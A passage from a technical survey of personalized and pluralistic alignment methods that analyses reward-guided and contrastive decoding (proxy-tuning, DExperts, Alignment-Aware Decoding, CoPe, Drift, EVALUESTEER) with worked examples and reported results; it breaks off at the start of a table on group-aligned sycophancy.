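How much people disagree also matters. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that, on Reddit summaries rated by several people, an average of 84% chose the majority's option. A single reward that always predicted the majority would be right about 84% of the time on those pairs. That figure is somewhat inflated because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. The best method in Cai and colleagues' table reached only 70%, though on a wider set of pairs. Most of that method's errors probably concern preferences that people share,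 so improving the common reward could help more than personalising it.

The two sides also disagree about what to measure. Most studies measure how often a reward model picks the preferred response from an existing pair. *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* instead measures policy accuracy, which is how often a language model under reward-guided decoding correctly distinguishes the preferred response from the other one. The two measures had a Kendall rank correlation of only 0.08 to 0.31, so the more accurate of two reward models also gives better guidance in only 54% to 66% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

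A one-point gain in a reward's accuracy may not improve the text that people read, which is a serious problem for anyone who builds rewards for decoding. The paper therefore introduces Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that includes users' own responses, so researchers can compare generated text with them.

Ma and colleagues claim that a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts how well it guides a language model. Across six reward models, they report correlations of 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. These are higher than the correlations for two earlier benchmarks, but with six models, a rank correlation below about 0.89 is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

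### When different users make a reward easier to learn

Kang asks when a system can learn shared features and personal weights efficiently. In Kang's model, users arrive one at a time with a prompt, the system offers responses, and the user picks one. The system's regret for a prompt is the reward of the best response for that user minus the reward of the response the system would have ranked first. Kang sums this regret over all rounds.

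According to the theorem, if users are diverse enough, total regret stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are, so the system eventually almost stops making mistakes. Users are diverse enough when their weights together cover every direction in feature space that could change which response is best. Otherwise, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

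The two groups in the career example pass this test. Suppose instead that the second group's weights were 0.4 and 0.1, half of the first group's, and that the system scored a response one point too high on directness and four points too low on regard for family. The error would change the first group's reward by 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0 and the second group's by 0.4 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0, so neither group's choices could reveal it. The choices of a third group, with weights in a different ratio, would reveal it.

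For a developer, this suggests recruiting people who differ in what they value, not just more people. A dataset drawn mostly from two countries could leave some features poorly learned, which would make the reward less accurate for a new population that cares about those features. Kang's theorems don't cover new populations, because they assume a fixed set of users who are all present from the start.

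They also do little to settle the practical dispute. Logarithmic regret only doubles between a thousand rounds and a million, so a learner with such regret would make fewer and fewer mistakes per response even without diversity. Every experiment above also used a fixed dataset for learning, a case that Kang treats separately. Kang's theorem for that case gets its fast rate without assuming diversity, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that diversity is necessary.

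Kang tested the predictions only in simulation, with ten artificial users, ten features and 400,000 rounds. Regret levelled off early, as the theory predicts, but the simulation had 40,000 comparisons per user, compared with about 18 turns per person in PRISM. The theory also assumes that every user has a clear favourite response and that the formula $w_u \cdot \phi$ is exactly right, and real preferences satisfy neither assumption very well.

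### A few rewards that vote

Halpern and colleagues drop the goal of knowing who wants what. They train a small set of rewards so that, for any two responses, the share of rewards that prefer the first matches the share of people who do. If the rewards have weights $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_k$ that add up to one, the predicted share is

$$\hat p(x, y_1, y_2) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}[\,r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\,]$$

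where the bracketed term is 1 if reward $j$ prefers $y_1$ and 0 otherwise. The set is pairwise calibrated to within $\varepsilon$ if the average squared difference between this and the true share is at most $\varepsilon$.

In the previous section's pooled example, 58% of raters preferred response 1. In a calibrated set, the rewards that favor response 1 would have a total weight of 0.58, and those that favor the other response would have 0.42. For each answer, the decoder can draw one reward at random according to these weights and follow it. Response 1 then appears about 58% of the time, even with very strong guidance. Under the single pooled reward, its share rose with the guidance weight, so drawing from a set of rewards suits distributional alignment better. Halpern and colleagues also suggest showing users answers from all the rewards, or letting each user choose the one that fits.

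A small set of rewards can be enough. Halpern and colleagues prove that about $1/\varepsilon$ rewards can match the split in a population's preferences with an average squared error of at most $\varepsilon$. To see why, suppose we pick $k$ people at random and use each one's preferences as a reward. The share of them who prefer response 1 differs from the true share $p$ by an average squared error of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. So 25 rewards keep the typical error within ten percentage points. But nobody observes people's complete preferences, and finding a perfectly calibrated set, one that matches the true shares exactly, is computationally intractable in general, even for a single prompt.

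They also worry that some of the rewards could represent extreme views, and prove that removing these outliers worsens calibration by only a limited amount. A reward's disagreement rate is how often it and a randomly chosen person prefer different responses. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and outliers are rewards whose disagreement rate exceeds three times the lowest achievable rate plus 40 percentage points, the guarantee allows an error of up to 0.36 after removal. This is a loose bound, since a set of rewards that split its votes evenly on every pair would have an error of at most 0.25.

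In practice, the method trains the rewards one after another. The first is trained to match the vote shares as closely as possible. If it scores response 1 higher in a pair where response 1 got 58% of the votes, its vote counts as 100%, which leaves an error of −42 points. The next reward trains on these errors, which push it towards response 2 on such pairs. The procedure then adjusts all the weights and repeats.

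Training requires several judgements of each pair but no information about who gave them, so the method can be used where privacy rules or missing records make it impossible to form groups. Without that information, the rewards don't correspond to real groups, because many different populations could produce the same vote shares.

Halpern and colleagues trained sets of eight rewards on four datasets, starting from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. With only two to four rewards, the sets matched the vote shares on new prompts better than any single reward could if it assigned all the votes in each pair to one response. This benchmark is easier to beat than it sounds because it ignores the single reward's Bradley-Terry probability. If 58% of voters prefer response 1, assigning it all the votes gives a squared error of 0.18, but the same reward's Bradley-Terry probability could be exactly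 58%, for an error of zero. A set of rewards adds several coherent points of view, each of which a decoder can follow. The rewards ranked responses differently from one another, with the least variety on the Reddit summaries. Halpern and colleagues did not use them to guide decoding token by token.

To serve a new population, a developer would need judgements from several of its members on the same pairs. The developer might not need new rewards, because they could keep the existing set and refit only the weights to the new vote shares, which with eight rewards means fitting seven free numbers. No one has tested whether eight rewards trained on one population's disagreements can reproduce another's.

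## How can the difference between two models' probabilities serve as a reward?

The shared rewards in the previous section come from networks trained to score responses. A reward can also come from a language model that has had preference training. The difference between its log-probabilities and those of the model it started from is a reward, so a decoder can use it without a separate reward model.

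### Rearranging the tilted distribution

Suppose tuning has turned a starting model $p^-$ into the tilted distribution for some reward $r$:

$$p^+(y \mid x) = \frac{p^-(y \mid x)\, e^{w r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{w} \log \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)} + \frac{1}{w} \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every response to a prompt, so a decoder can ignore it. The rest is the log-ratio reward, which equals $r$ up to scale. DPO relies on this rearrangement. Rafailov and colleagues replaced the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with the log-ratio, so training on preference pairs produces both a tuned model and a reward.

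In the introduction's example, the starting model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and tilting at $w = 1$ changes them to 0.28, 0.38 and 0.34. The log-ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, which are the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each reduced by $\log Z \approx 0.77$.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the log-ratio is also a sum over tokens:

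$$\log \frac{p^+(y \mid x)}{p^-(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{p^+(y_t \mid x, y^{t-1})}{p^-(y_t \mid x, y^{t-1})}$$

The two models therefore give every token in the vocabulary a score at each step. *Alignment-Aware Decoding* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the tuned model is exactly the tilted distribution, a token's log-ratio is proportional to how much the token improves the response's prospects, assuming that the steering continues to the end. In the example, "Perhaps" rises from 40% to 72%, for a log-ratio of 0.59. Adding the log-ratios to the starting model's log-probabilities gives the correct 72%, whereas controlled decoding gives 70%.

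Real tuned models only approximate the tilted distribution, but *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) reports a strong linear correlation between log-ratios and the scores of a conventional reward model.

### Adding the difference to a third model

Steering the starting model with its own log-ratio at $w = 1$ just reproduces the tuned model. The method becomes more useful when a small pair of models steers a larger one, $p$:

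$$\pi(z) \propto p(z) \left(\frac{p^+(z)}{p^-(z)}\right)^{w}$$

This is the same as adding $w$ times the difference between the small models' logits to the large model's logits. For one step with three possible tokens and $w = 1$, the calculation is as follows:

| Token | Base model | Tuned | Untuned | Log-ratio | Base × ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.69 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
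| Second | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.41 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The tuned model gives the first and third tokens the same probability, but the first scores lower because tuning halved its probability. GenARM instead adds a trained model's log-probabilities without subtracting a starting model's.

The result is no longer exact, because the log-ratio reflects how the small model would finish the text. The mismatch can also worsen distributional alignment. Suppose tuning moved a small model's answers about car-free streets from 60%, 30% and 10% to the residents' 50%, 30% and 20%. If a larger model answers 20%, 30% and 50%, adding the log-ratio gives about 11%, 20% and 68%, which is further from the residents' views. The log-ratio contains only the change that tuning made, so adding it produces the residents' shares only if the larger model starts with the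 same shares as the small model before tuning.

### Very unlikely tokens and the plausibility cut-off

The ratio of two models' probabilities can be large even when both probabilities are negligible. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a large model assigned the nonsensical token "NetMessage" a probability of $3 \times 10^{-9}$ and a small one assigned it $8 \times 10^{-14}$. The log-ratio is above 10, far higher than for any sensible continuation. Training does little to make such tiny probabilities accurate, so the ratio is mostly noise.

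The opposite problem is that obvious tokens can get a low reward. After "unic", both models gave the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its log-ratio was only 0.0006. A decoder that chose tokens by this ratio alone would have picked a different token.

Li and colleagues solve both problems with a plausibility cut-off. The decoder considers only tokens whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times that of the most likely token, and they set $\alpha$ to 0.1. If the top token has a probability of 0.5, the others need at least 0.05. If it has 0.99, the others need at least 0.099 but share only 0.01, so the decoder has to choose the top token.

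The cut-off matters less when a decoder adds the log-ratio to a base model's logits. The probability of "NetMessage" would rise from three in a billion to roughly one in ten thousand, which rarely matters at a single step but can over a long text.

A cut-off based on the base model's probabilities means the decoder can never write a word that a population uses but that has a very low probability under the base model. The two newer methods below avoid this by applying the cut-off to the tuned model's probabilities.

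### From DExperts to proxy-tuning

The formula is older than DPO. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) used it in *DExperts* to make GPT-2 Large less toxic, but did not interpret the ratio as a reward. They tuned an "expert" on about 1.4 million non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" on about 160,000 toxic ones. They then subtracted the anti-expert's logits from the expert's and added twice the difference to the base model's logits. They restricted decoding to tokens that were likely under the base model. The figures below come from 25 continuations of each prompt, scored by Perspective API.

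| Decoder | Chance of at least one toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Expert alone | 46.4% | 40.6 |
| Base model with anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Base model with both | 12.8% | 32.4 |

The expert alone barely helped, so most of the benefit came from the contrast. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, judging the steered text less toxic than GPT-2's only ten percentage points more often than they judged it more toxic.

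With only about 650 comments for each of the two models and three minutes of training on one GPU, toxicity fell to about the level of GeDi, the strongest earlier method in the comparison. Modeling a population's preferences would probably require more data, because the differences between two countries' preferences are usually less obvious than those between toxic and ordinary comments.

Contrastive decoding followed in 2022 and required no tuning. Li and colleagues subtracted the log-probabilities of a small model, OPT-125M, from those of a larger one, OPT-13B, because small models produce repetitive or incoherent text more often. The difference favours text that is typical of a more capable model, but it doesn't measure what any group prefers.

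*Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, from Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), applied the DExperts formula to a general assistant. They steered Llama 2 base models with 13 and 70 billion parameters by adding the difference between the 7B chat model and the 7B base model. By their measure, this proxy-tuning closed 91% of the gap between the base model and the official chat model at 13B, and 88% at 70B. The results at 70B were:

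| Test | 70B base | 7B chat alone | 70B proxy-tuned | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm instructions, win rate | 3.7 | 82.5 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GSM maths problems, accuracy | 9.6 | 23.0 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
| ToxiGen, toxic responses (lower is better) | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 42.3 | 55.9 | 59.2 | 68.3 |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 53.9 | 81.3 | 85.1 | 79.6 |

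The 88% is less impressive given that the 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of the gap by the same measure, because the base model does so badly on tests that require it to answer as an assistant. Proxy-tuning improves on the 7B chat model, most clearly in mathematics, but even there it closes only about half of the gap.

The larger model added almost nothing on programming. A 7B model specialised in Python solved 68.9% of the CodexEval problems within ten attempts. Using it to steer the 70B base model raised this to 70.7%, while a directly tuned 70B model solved 89.2%. On DS-1000, another programming test, the steered 70B model did worse than the 7B specialist alone.

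Proxy-tuning uses no cut-off, and one of its successes depended on that. A 7B model tuned on maths solutions had learned to write four hash signs before its final answer, a format the base models hardly ever use on their own. The steered models used it in more than 99.7% of their answers.

The weight on the difference controls the strength of steering. When Liu, Han and colleagues raised it from 0.2 to 2, answers to TruthfulQA became more truthful, but their informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that strong steering makes the model decline to answer more often.

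### Alignment-Aware Decoding

A DPO model still partly favors the responses its starting model favored. In the example with A, B and C, the tuned model's most likely response is B, at 38%, although C has the highest reward. Alignment-Aware Decoding (AAD) removes this influence by ranking tokens by their log-ratio alone. At each step, it picks the token with the highest log-ratio among those whose probability under the tuned model is at least a tenth of the most likely token's. In the example, it would produce "Perhaps" and then C.

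AAD has no guidance weight, so only the cut-off limits how strongly it optimizes the reward. The cut-off removes noise from tokens to which the tuned model assigns low probability, but it can't correct a mistake that the tuned model learned from its preference data, because the model assigns high probability to text containing that mistake.

Berdoz and colleagues tested AAD with four Llama and Qwen models on six preference datasets. They tuned each model on 10% of a dataset's training pairs and scored its outputs with a reward model trained on much more data. AAD had the highest average reward in all 24 combinations. The results for the 8B Llama model on three of the datasets, each with its own reward scale, were:

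| Decoder | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model, greedy | 0.87 | −1.13 | 13.25 |
| DPO model, greedy | 0.98 | −1.08 | 13.64 |
| DPO model, best-of-2 | 1.06 | −0.91 | 14.15 |
| Starting model plus log-ratio | 1.27 | −0.98 | 15.57 |
| AAD | 2.22 | −0.34 | 19.27 |

Best-of-2 takes about as much computation as AAD. Best-of-K needed K = 4 to match AAD on Skywork, and on two other datasets it still performed worse at K = 50.

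The derivation requires subtracting the model that tuning started from, and the experiments support this. When Berdoz and colleagues subtracted a generic 1B or 3B Llama assistant instead, the reward on Skywork fell to 13.08 and 10.88, both lower than the DPO model's reward with plain greedy decoding.

Human judges also preferred AAD, but not always by as much. In 502 comparisons by 40 people, AAD beat best-of-2 73.5% of the time. It beat greedy decoding of the DPO model 58.7% of the time, compared with 72% when the reward model was the judge. If the comparisons were spread evenly over the four baselines, the margin of error is about nine points, so the advantage over greedy decoding is borderline. That advantage was larger when GPT-4-turbo judged responses from OLMo-2, a family of open models. There, AAD beat greedy decoding 71.5% of the time at 7B and 75.2% at 13B.

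The main results used adapters. When Berdoz and colleagues tuned all the weights instead, AAD's lead shrank, and on HH-RLHF adding the log-ratio to the starting model worked better. They think the model learns more of the preferences under full tuning, which leaves less for the decoder to recover. Results were mixed for models trained with PPO. On Skywork, AAD scored 3.02, compared with 7.22 for greedy decoding. In theory PPO has the same tilted target distribution as DPO, so this failure suggests that the log-ratio's quality as a reward depends on how well the model was tuned.

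The test most relevant to small populations varied the amount of preference data. With all the Skywork training data and full tuning, AAD beat best-of-2 in 74.6% of comparisons. With 5% of the data it won 59.9%, and with 1% it won only 51.1%, at a lower average reward.

### CoPe contrasts one user with everyone else

*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to individual users. Its method, CoPe, starts with a shared model that has learned a writing task from many people, then trains an adapter for each user on that user's past writing. CoPe then trains the adapter further with DPO. For each training prompt, it samples three texts from the shared model, picks the one with the lowest log-ratio as the least like the user, and trains the adapter to prefer the user's real text over it.

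The decoder scores each token by

$$\log p_{\text{user}}(z) - \alpha \log p_{\text{shared}}(z)$$

and takes the highest-scoring token that passes a cut-off of one tenth. ($\alpha$ here is the weight of the contrast, not the cut-off.) Bu and colleagues set it to 0.1 for long texts and 0.3 for short ones. At 0.1, the score is 90% the user model's own log-probability and 10% the log-ratio, so CoPe makes much milder use of the contrast than AAD does.

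The CoPe experiments used Mistral-7B and the 100 users with the longest histories in each task. ROUGE-L measures how closely a generated text matches the user's own text in wording and word order.

| Task | Average items in a user's history | Shared model | User's adapter | CoPe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper abstracts | 1,297 | 0.204 | 0.218 | 0.239 |
| Product reviews | 759 | 0.122 | 0.134 | 0.146 |
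| Reddit posts | 261 | 0.107 | 0.112 | 0.120 |
| News headlines | 270 | 0.179 | 0.182 | 0.184 |
| Paper titles | 444 | 0.456 | 0.454 | 0.461 |

On average, CoPe scored 10.6% higher than the shared model and 5.7% higher than a user's adapter with ordinary training. The improvement on short texts was tiny. On abstracts, the contrast alone raised the adapter's score from 0.218 to 0.232, DPO alone raised it to 0.230, and the two together raised it to 0.239, so the contrast raises the score of an adapter that has already had both stages of training by about 4%.

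Subtracting the original Mistral model instead of the shared one gave the worst results. This makes sense because the difference would then also include everything the shared model had learned about the task.

The users in this test had hundreds of past texts each, while PRISM participants have about 18 turns each. Resembling a user's writing is also a different goal from giving answers the user prefers, since someone who writes rambling reviews may still want concise advice.

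### Each population still needs a tuned model

CoPe uses no external reward model, as Bu and colleagues say. They also describe it as working without additional training procedures, but each user still needs an adapter, which CoPe trains in two stages, and enough data to train it. CoPe thus replaces training a reward model with tuning a model for each user.

Tuning a model for a country with DPO takes the same kind of preference pairs as training a reward model, so the labelling costs estimated earlier don't change. If the tuning uses an adapter, the untuned model needs no extra storage, because it is the same network with the adapter switched off.

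The clearest advantage is that the large model needs no tuning. Training a 7B model for each population takes about a tenth of the computation of training a 70B one on the same data, and the same pair of small models could also steer a later base model. A developer may find a suitable tuned model online and avoid training one. But the log-ratio then includes everything that tuning changed. If the model was tuned on a country's internet forums, the log-ratio would reward the forums' slang, topics and hostile tone along with any opinions typical of the country.

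All the models must share a vocabulary, because the formula combines their scores token by token. AAD and CoPe meet this condition because each method uses two models with the same origin, but a small pair and an unrelated large model may not. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) avoids the need for a shared vocabulary by combining the models' predictions for bytes, the units in which computers store text. It steered Llama-3.1-8B with a pair of 1B models from the OLMo 2 family, and the steered model consistently beat both the Llama base model and the tuned OLMo model.

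The decoder also needs the base model's probabilities, which commercial providers may restrict. Liu, Han and colleagues could see the probabilities of only GPT-3.5's five most likely tokens. They raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions about recent news from 54.2% to 56.5%, but couldn't steer longer answers.

Finally, each extra model adds a forward pass for every token. A 128-token response with proxy-tuning takes 128 calls to the base model and 128 to each of the two small models. Liu, Han and colleagues found that proxy-tuning took 2.5 times as long as a directly tuned model of the same size to generate 512 tokens at 13B, and 1.6 times as long at 70B. Running the three models in parallel removed most of the delay but used three GPUs instead of one. AAD runs at about half the speed of greedy decoding on one GPU and about three-quarters of the speed on two.

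None of these experiments used the preferences of a country or community, so we don't know how well a log-ratio captures them. A developer without the data to tune a model for each population can instead get both sets of probabilities from one model by giving it two different prompts.

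## Can a description of the population replace a trained reward?

A language model whose prompt includes the sentence "the user lives in Portugal" assigns different probabilities from the same model without it. The difference between the two log-probabilities is a log-ratio reward that needs no preference labels, no tuning and no second set of weights. If $d$ is the description, $x$ the prompt with the text so far, and $z$ a possible next token, the decoder samples from

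$$\pi(z) \propto p(z \mid x) \left(\frac{p(z \mid d, x)}{p(z \mid x)}\right)^{w}$$

This is the formula from the previous section, with the description in place of tuning.

At $w = 1$, $p(z \mid x)$ cancels and leaves $p(z \mid d, x)$, the model's distribution when the description is in the prompt. The decoder then reproduces plain prompting with about twice the computation, so it can only improve on plain prompting at other weights. A $w$ between 0 and 1 weakens the description's effect, a $w$ above 1 amplifies it, and a negative $w$ steers away from the description.

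Suppose the user asks what to cook for dinner and the model can give three answers. The columns for $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ show the model's probabilities without and with the description, and the other columns are calculated from the formula.

| Answer | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta | 60% | 61% | 60% | 50% | 28% |
| Chicken | 38% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 11% |
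| Grilled sardines | 2% | 4% | 8% | 27% | 61% |

The description makes sardines four times as likely. Each further increase of 1 in $w$ multiplies their weight by four before rescaling, so they are the most common answer by $w = 3$. If people in Portugal want sardines about a quarter of the time, the plain prompt is too weak and $w = 2$ is about right. If they want them 8% of the time, any amplification makes the answers less accurate. We can't tell which is true from the probabilities alone, so choosing $w$ requires some data from the population.

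Bayes' rule shows what this reward measures. If we treat the model's probabilities as one consistent distribution over descriptions and answers $y$, then

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid d, x)}{p(y \mid x)} = \log \frac{p(d \mid x, y)}{p(d \mid x)}$$

The right side measures how strongly an answer suggests that the description applies. Pasta gets a reward of zero because it is equally likely with and without the description, even though it is the most common answer in both cases. Sardines get the highest reward because they are the most distinctive answer. A preference reward would instead measure how much people in Portugal like each answer. A large $w$ favours answers that are typical of a group in the model's training text but not especially popular within the group, which is close to what people mean by a stereotype.

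### Context Steering and opposed prompts

*Context Steering* (He, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) controls how strongly a model personalises its answers by using the difference between the model's predictions with and without a context. The context can be personal, demographic or cultural. For example, a toddler and a physics professor should get different explanations of Newton's second law. The method can also reduce the context's influence, so a developer could use it when a model gives too much weight to a user's background.

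A decoder can also contrast two descriptions. In *STEER-Away*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Trache (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B one context describing a respectful assistant and another describing a hostile one. The decoder subtracts the hostile logits from the respectful ones and adds $w$ times the difference to the model's ordinary logits. This is the DExperts formula with two prompts instead of two tuned models. Here $w = 1$ does not reproduce an ordinary prompt, because the base logits come from neither context.

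Trache wrote a pair of contexts for each of six kinds of toxicity, such as insults and threats. To personalize the choice of contexts, Trache used people's ratings in PRISM to find the kind each person seemed most sensitive to, then compared the toxicity scores of the model's answer with those of the response the person had accepted.

At a weight of 2.2, the strongest setting, the average distance between the two sets of scores was 12.65% smaller than without steering. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by less than 1%. When the decoder subtracted the hostile context without adding the respectful one, the distance shrank by 9.58% and MMLU accuracy fell more.

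But at a weight of 0.25, both versions did worse than no steering, by 8.65% and 15.28%. Trache suggests that a weak signal can't overcome the model's usual preferences, but that would explain an improvement near zero, not a clear loss. The measure may be too noisy for differences of this size, in which case the 12.65% is uncertain too. It also uses a model with no special context as the baseline, so it doesn't show whether the respectful prompt alone would have done as well.

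### How Drift sets its weights

Many people can't describe exactly what they like, so *Drift* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) uses a person's choices to decide how strongly to apply each of many short prompts.

Drift starts with about 40 attributes, such as "concise", "emotional" and "technical". To score a response for emotion, a small language model computes the response's log-probability under the prompt "You are an emotional AI assistant" and subtracts the response's log-probability under "You are an AI assistant". Each attribute has its own prompt-difference reward, and nobody has to label text as emotional.

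The next step compares these scores with the user's choices. For every pair of responses, Drift subtracts the rejected response's score from the chosen one's. Suppose a user has made two choices:

| | Concise | Emotional |
|---|---|---|
| First choice, chosen minus rejected | +2 | −3 |
| Second choice, chosen minus rejected | +1 | −1 |
| Sum | +3 | −4 |
| Weight | 0.6 | −0.8 |

The weights are the sums divided by 5, the length of the vector (3, −4), so their squares add up to one. This user likes concise answers and dislikes emotional ones, so for each token the decoder adds 0.6 times the effect of the "concise" prompt to the large model's logits and subtracts 0.8 times the effect of the "emotional" prompt, with $w$ multiplying the total.

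Kim and colleagues derive this rule from the Bradley-Terry model. They replace the probability of each choice with the reward gap that determines it, since the two rise together. This replacement is exact for a single choice but only an approximation for several, because the logistic function flattens out at large gaps, while a sum of gaps keeps growing. Long responses also tend to have larger log-ratios, so one choice between long responses can outweigh several between short ones.

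The simplicity is also an advantage. A new choice only changes the sums, so Drift needs no retraining. Kim and colleagues tried logistic regression, which fits the weights more flexibly, and found it unstable and less accurate when a user had made few choices, which is unsurprising with 40 attributes and 40 choices.

Applying Drift to a whole population could cause a different problem when its members disagree. If half of a country's people prefer concise answers and half prefer long ones, their contributions to the sum cancel. But Drift always rescales the weights to the same total length, which amplifies whatever small differences remain, including noise. A divided population would therefore receive guidance as strong as one with clear preferences.

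Decoding uses only the seven attributes with the largest weights, positive or negative. Each token therefore takes one call to the large model and eight to the small one, seven with attribute prompts and one with the plain prompt. When a one-billion-parameter model steers an eight-billion-parameter one, this roughly doubles the computation. The two models must share a tokenizer.

### What Drift found

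Most of the experiments used Perspective, a dataset in which GPT-4 chose between responses on behalf of invented people. It averages 7,645 choices per person, enough to train a separate "gold" reward model for each person to use in evaluation. With 50 choices, Drift predicted a person's other choices better than an ordinary reward model trained on 500. The researchers also tested both methods on six real PRISM users, each with more than 50 choices. With up to 40 choices for training, ordinary reward models were close to random guessing, while Drift still made useful predictions.

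Each of these reward models learned from only one person's choices. In the experiments described earlier, general and pooled reward models with no personal data often matched or beat personalised ones, so comparing against them would have been a harder test. Six people are also too few to conclude much about real users.

To test generation, Kim and colleagues gave each method 100 choices per invented person and counted how often its responses beat those of the unsteered Llama-8B.

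| Method | Win rate, gold reward model | Win rate, GPT judge |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 48% | 45% |
| DPO | 53% | 52% |
| DPA | 55% | 56% |
| ARGS | 51% | 50% |
| Best-of-10 | 53% | 54% |
| Drift | 61% | 63% |

DPA retrains the model using weights on five attributes that people labelled in another dataset, HelpSteer2. ARGS and best-of-10 relied on a reward model trained on the same 100 choices, so their poor results mostly show that 100 choices are too few to train one. Drift has an advantage because its attribute scores need no training.

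Drift also made the model's next-token predictions less certain, raising their average entropy from 0.27 to 0.63 bits. This makes the text more varied, but it also makes the model more likely to pick an unreliable token, so Kim and colleagues recommend combining Drift with top-k or nucleus sampling.

The weights are easy to interpret, which is unusual for a reward. For one PRISM user who said they used chatbots only for learning languages, Drift gave "concise" a strongly positive weight and "old-fashioned", "exclamatory" and "proverb" strongly negative ones, which fits that purpose. However, most of these attributes describe style, so they could probably distinguish communities that differ over blunt and gentle answers more easily than communities that disagree about immigration.

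The main comparison leaves out the simplest alternative, a prompt that describes the user. Every invented person in Perspective has a written persona, which GPT-4 followed when it made the choices, so the researchers could have put that persona in the model's prompt. They could also have put Drift's top attributes into one ordinary prompt, such as "You are a concise, unemotional AI assistant". Either test would have shown what the weighted logits add. Drift shows that choices can guide a model when no description is available, but neither its main results nor Trache's show that amplified guidance beats plain prompting.

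### Describing the population to the reward model

The description can go into the reward model's prompt instead. The reward model takes the description, the question and a response, then scores the response for that population. A general language model can also act as the judge if it is prompted to pick which of two responses the described person would prefer. One model can then serve every population without separate training, and a best-of-K decoder could use its scores directly. PAD also gives its reward model a description, but trains the model to use it.

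Elle tested whether three kinds of prompt moved the reward model's opinions on OpinionQA closer to those of the group described in the prompt. The first kind contained a short biography, such as "I was born as a female". The second instructed the model to answer as a member of the group, and the third presented a survey question about the trait that defines the group and the group's answer to it.

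Most models matched the groups better without a prompt. The prompts had statistically detectable effects, but the effect sizes were only 0.06 to 0.15, and some models hardly responded at all. These reward models had learned to score general answer quality, and that training would not have taught them to score answers differently because of a sentence about the reader.

Elle also used StereoSet, a dataset of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped continuations of the same sentences, to test whether the prompts changed the models' preference for stereotyped text. With demographic prompts, two of the five reward models became more likely to reward the stereotype, one became less likely, and two barely changed. So a developer can't assume that naming a group will make a reward model either more or less fair to it.

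### Why a full profile is harder to use than a short one

Newer models do respond to descriptions. In *EVALUESTEER*, Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested four language models as judges and two conventional reward models, all more recent than Elle's. They built 18 value profiles from real respondents to the World Values Survey (WVS), a questionnaire used in more than 100 countries. Each profile has about 200 statements on subjects such as religion and immigration. Combining the profiles with 16 sets of style preferences gave 288 artificial users.

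GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in values, style or both, and each model had to pick the one that fitted the user. With no profile, the best model was right 42% of the time. With the full profile, it reached about 75%. With only the profile statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%.

The 99% is high partly because Ghate and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-4.1 chose perfectly from the relevant facts. The loss of about 25 points still shows that the models failed to find the answer in the full profile or to give it enough weight. Letting GPT-4.1 Mini reason in writing before choosing raised its accuracy by five to six points when the profile contained values. The reward models that Ma and colleagues tested had similar difficulty picking out what mattered from a user's history.

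So a longer description of a population can make the reward worse. A developer would probably do better to give the reward model only the few survey results relevant to each question, rather than everything known about a country.

In some pairs, one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style. When the prompt didn't state which mattered more, all six models favoured style, by an average of 33 percentage points. A smaller test with four statements of each kind also showed a strong bias towards style, so the length of the full list of 200 value statements doesn't explain it. A decoder guided by a reward with this bias could produce text that matches a community's tone but contradicts its opinions.

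These measurements are clean because each artificial user's profile determines the right answer. But the benchmark only tests whether a model follows a profile, and a real person with the same survey answers might prefer the other response.

### What does naming a group draw out?

The main objection to both constructions is that a prompt can only draw out what the model already associates with a group. If those associations are thin, wrong or stereotyped, the reward will be too, and a larger $w$ makes the problem worse.

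The objection applies most strongly to labels such as "a Republican" or "a person from Chile", which contain no information about what the group thinks. It applies less to Drift, because the user's choices set the weights. If the model's version of "emotional" is unrelated to what a user prefers, that attribute's weight should end up near zero. An EVALUESTEER profile contains the relevant opinions, so the difficulty there is getting the model to use them.

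*Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (Zhao, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of naming a group in a model's prompt. The study used four models with three to eight billion parameters and 13 groups of Americans, defined by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. One version of each model had a single line in its prompt naming the group. Two others learned the group's opinions from training pairs based on survey answers, one by ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred replies and one by DPO. The figures below cover held-out questions on which the groups' most common answers differ.

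| Method | Chose the target group's answer | Chose another group's answer | Significant results, out of 20 |
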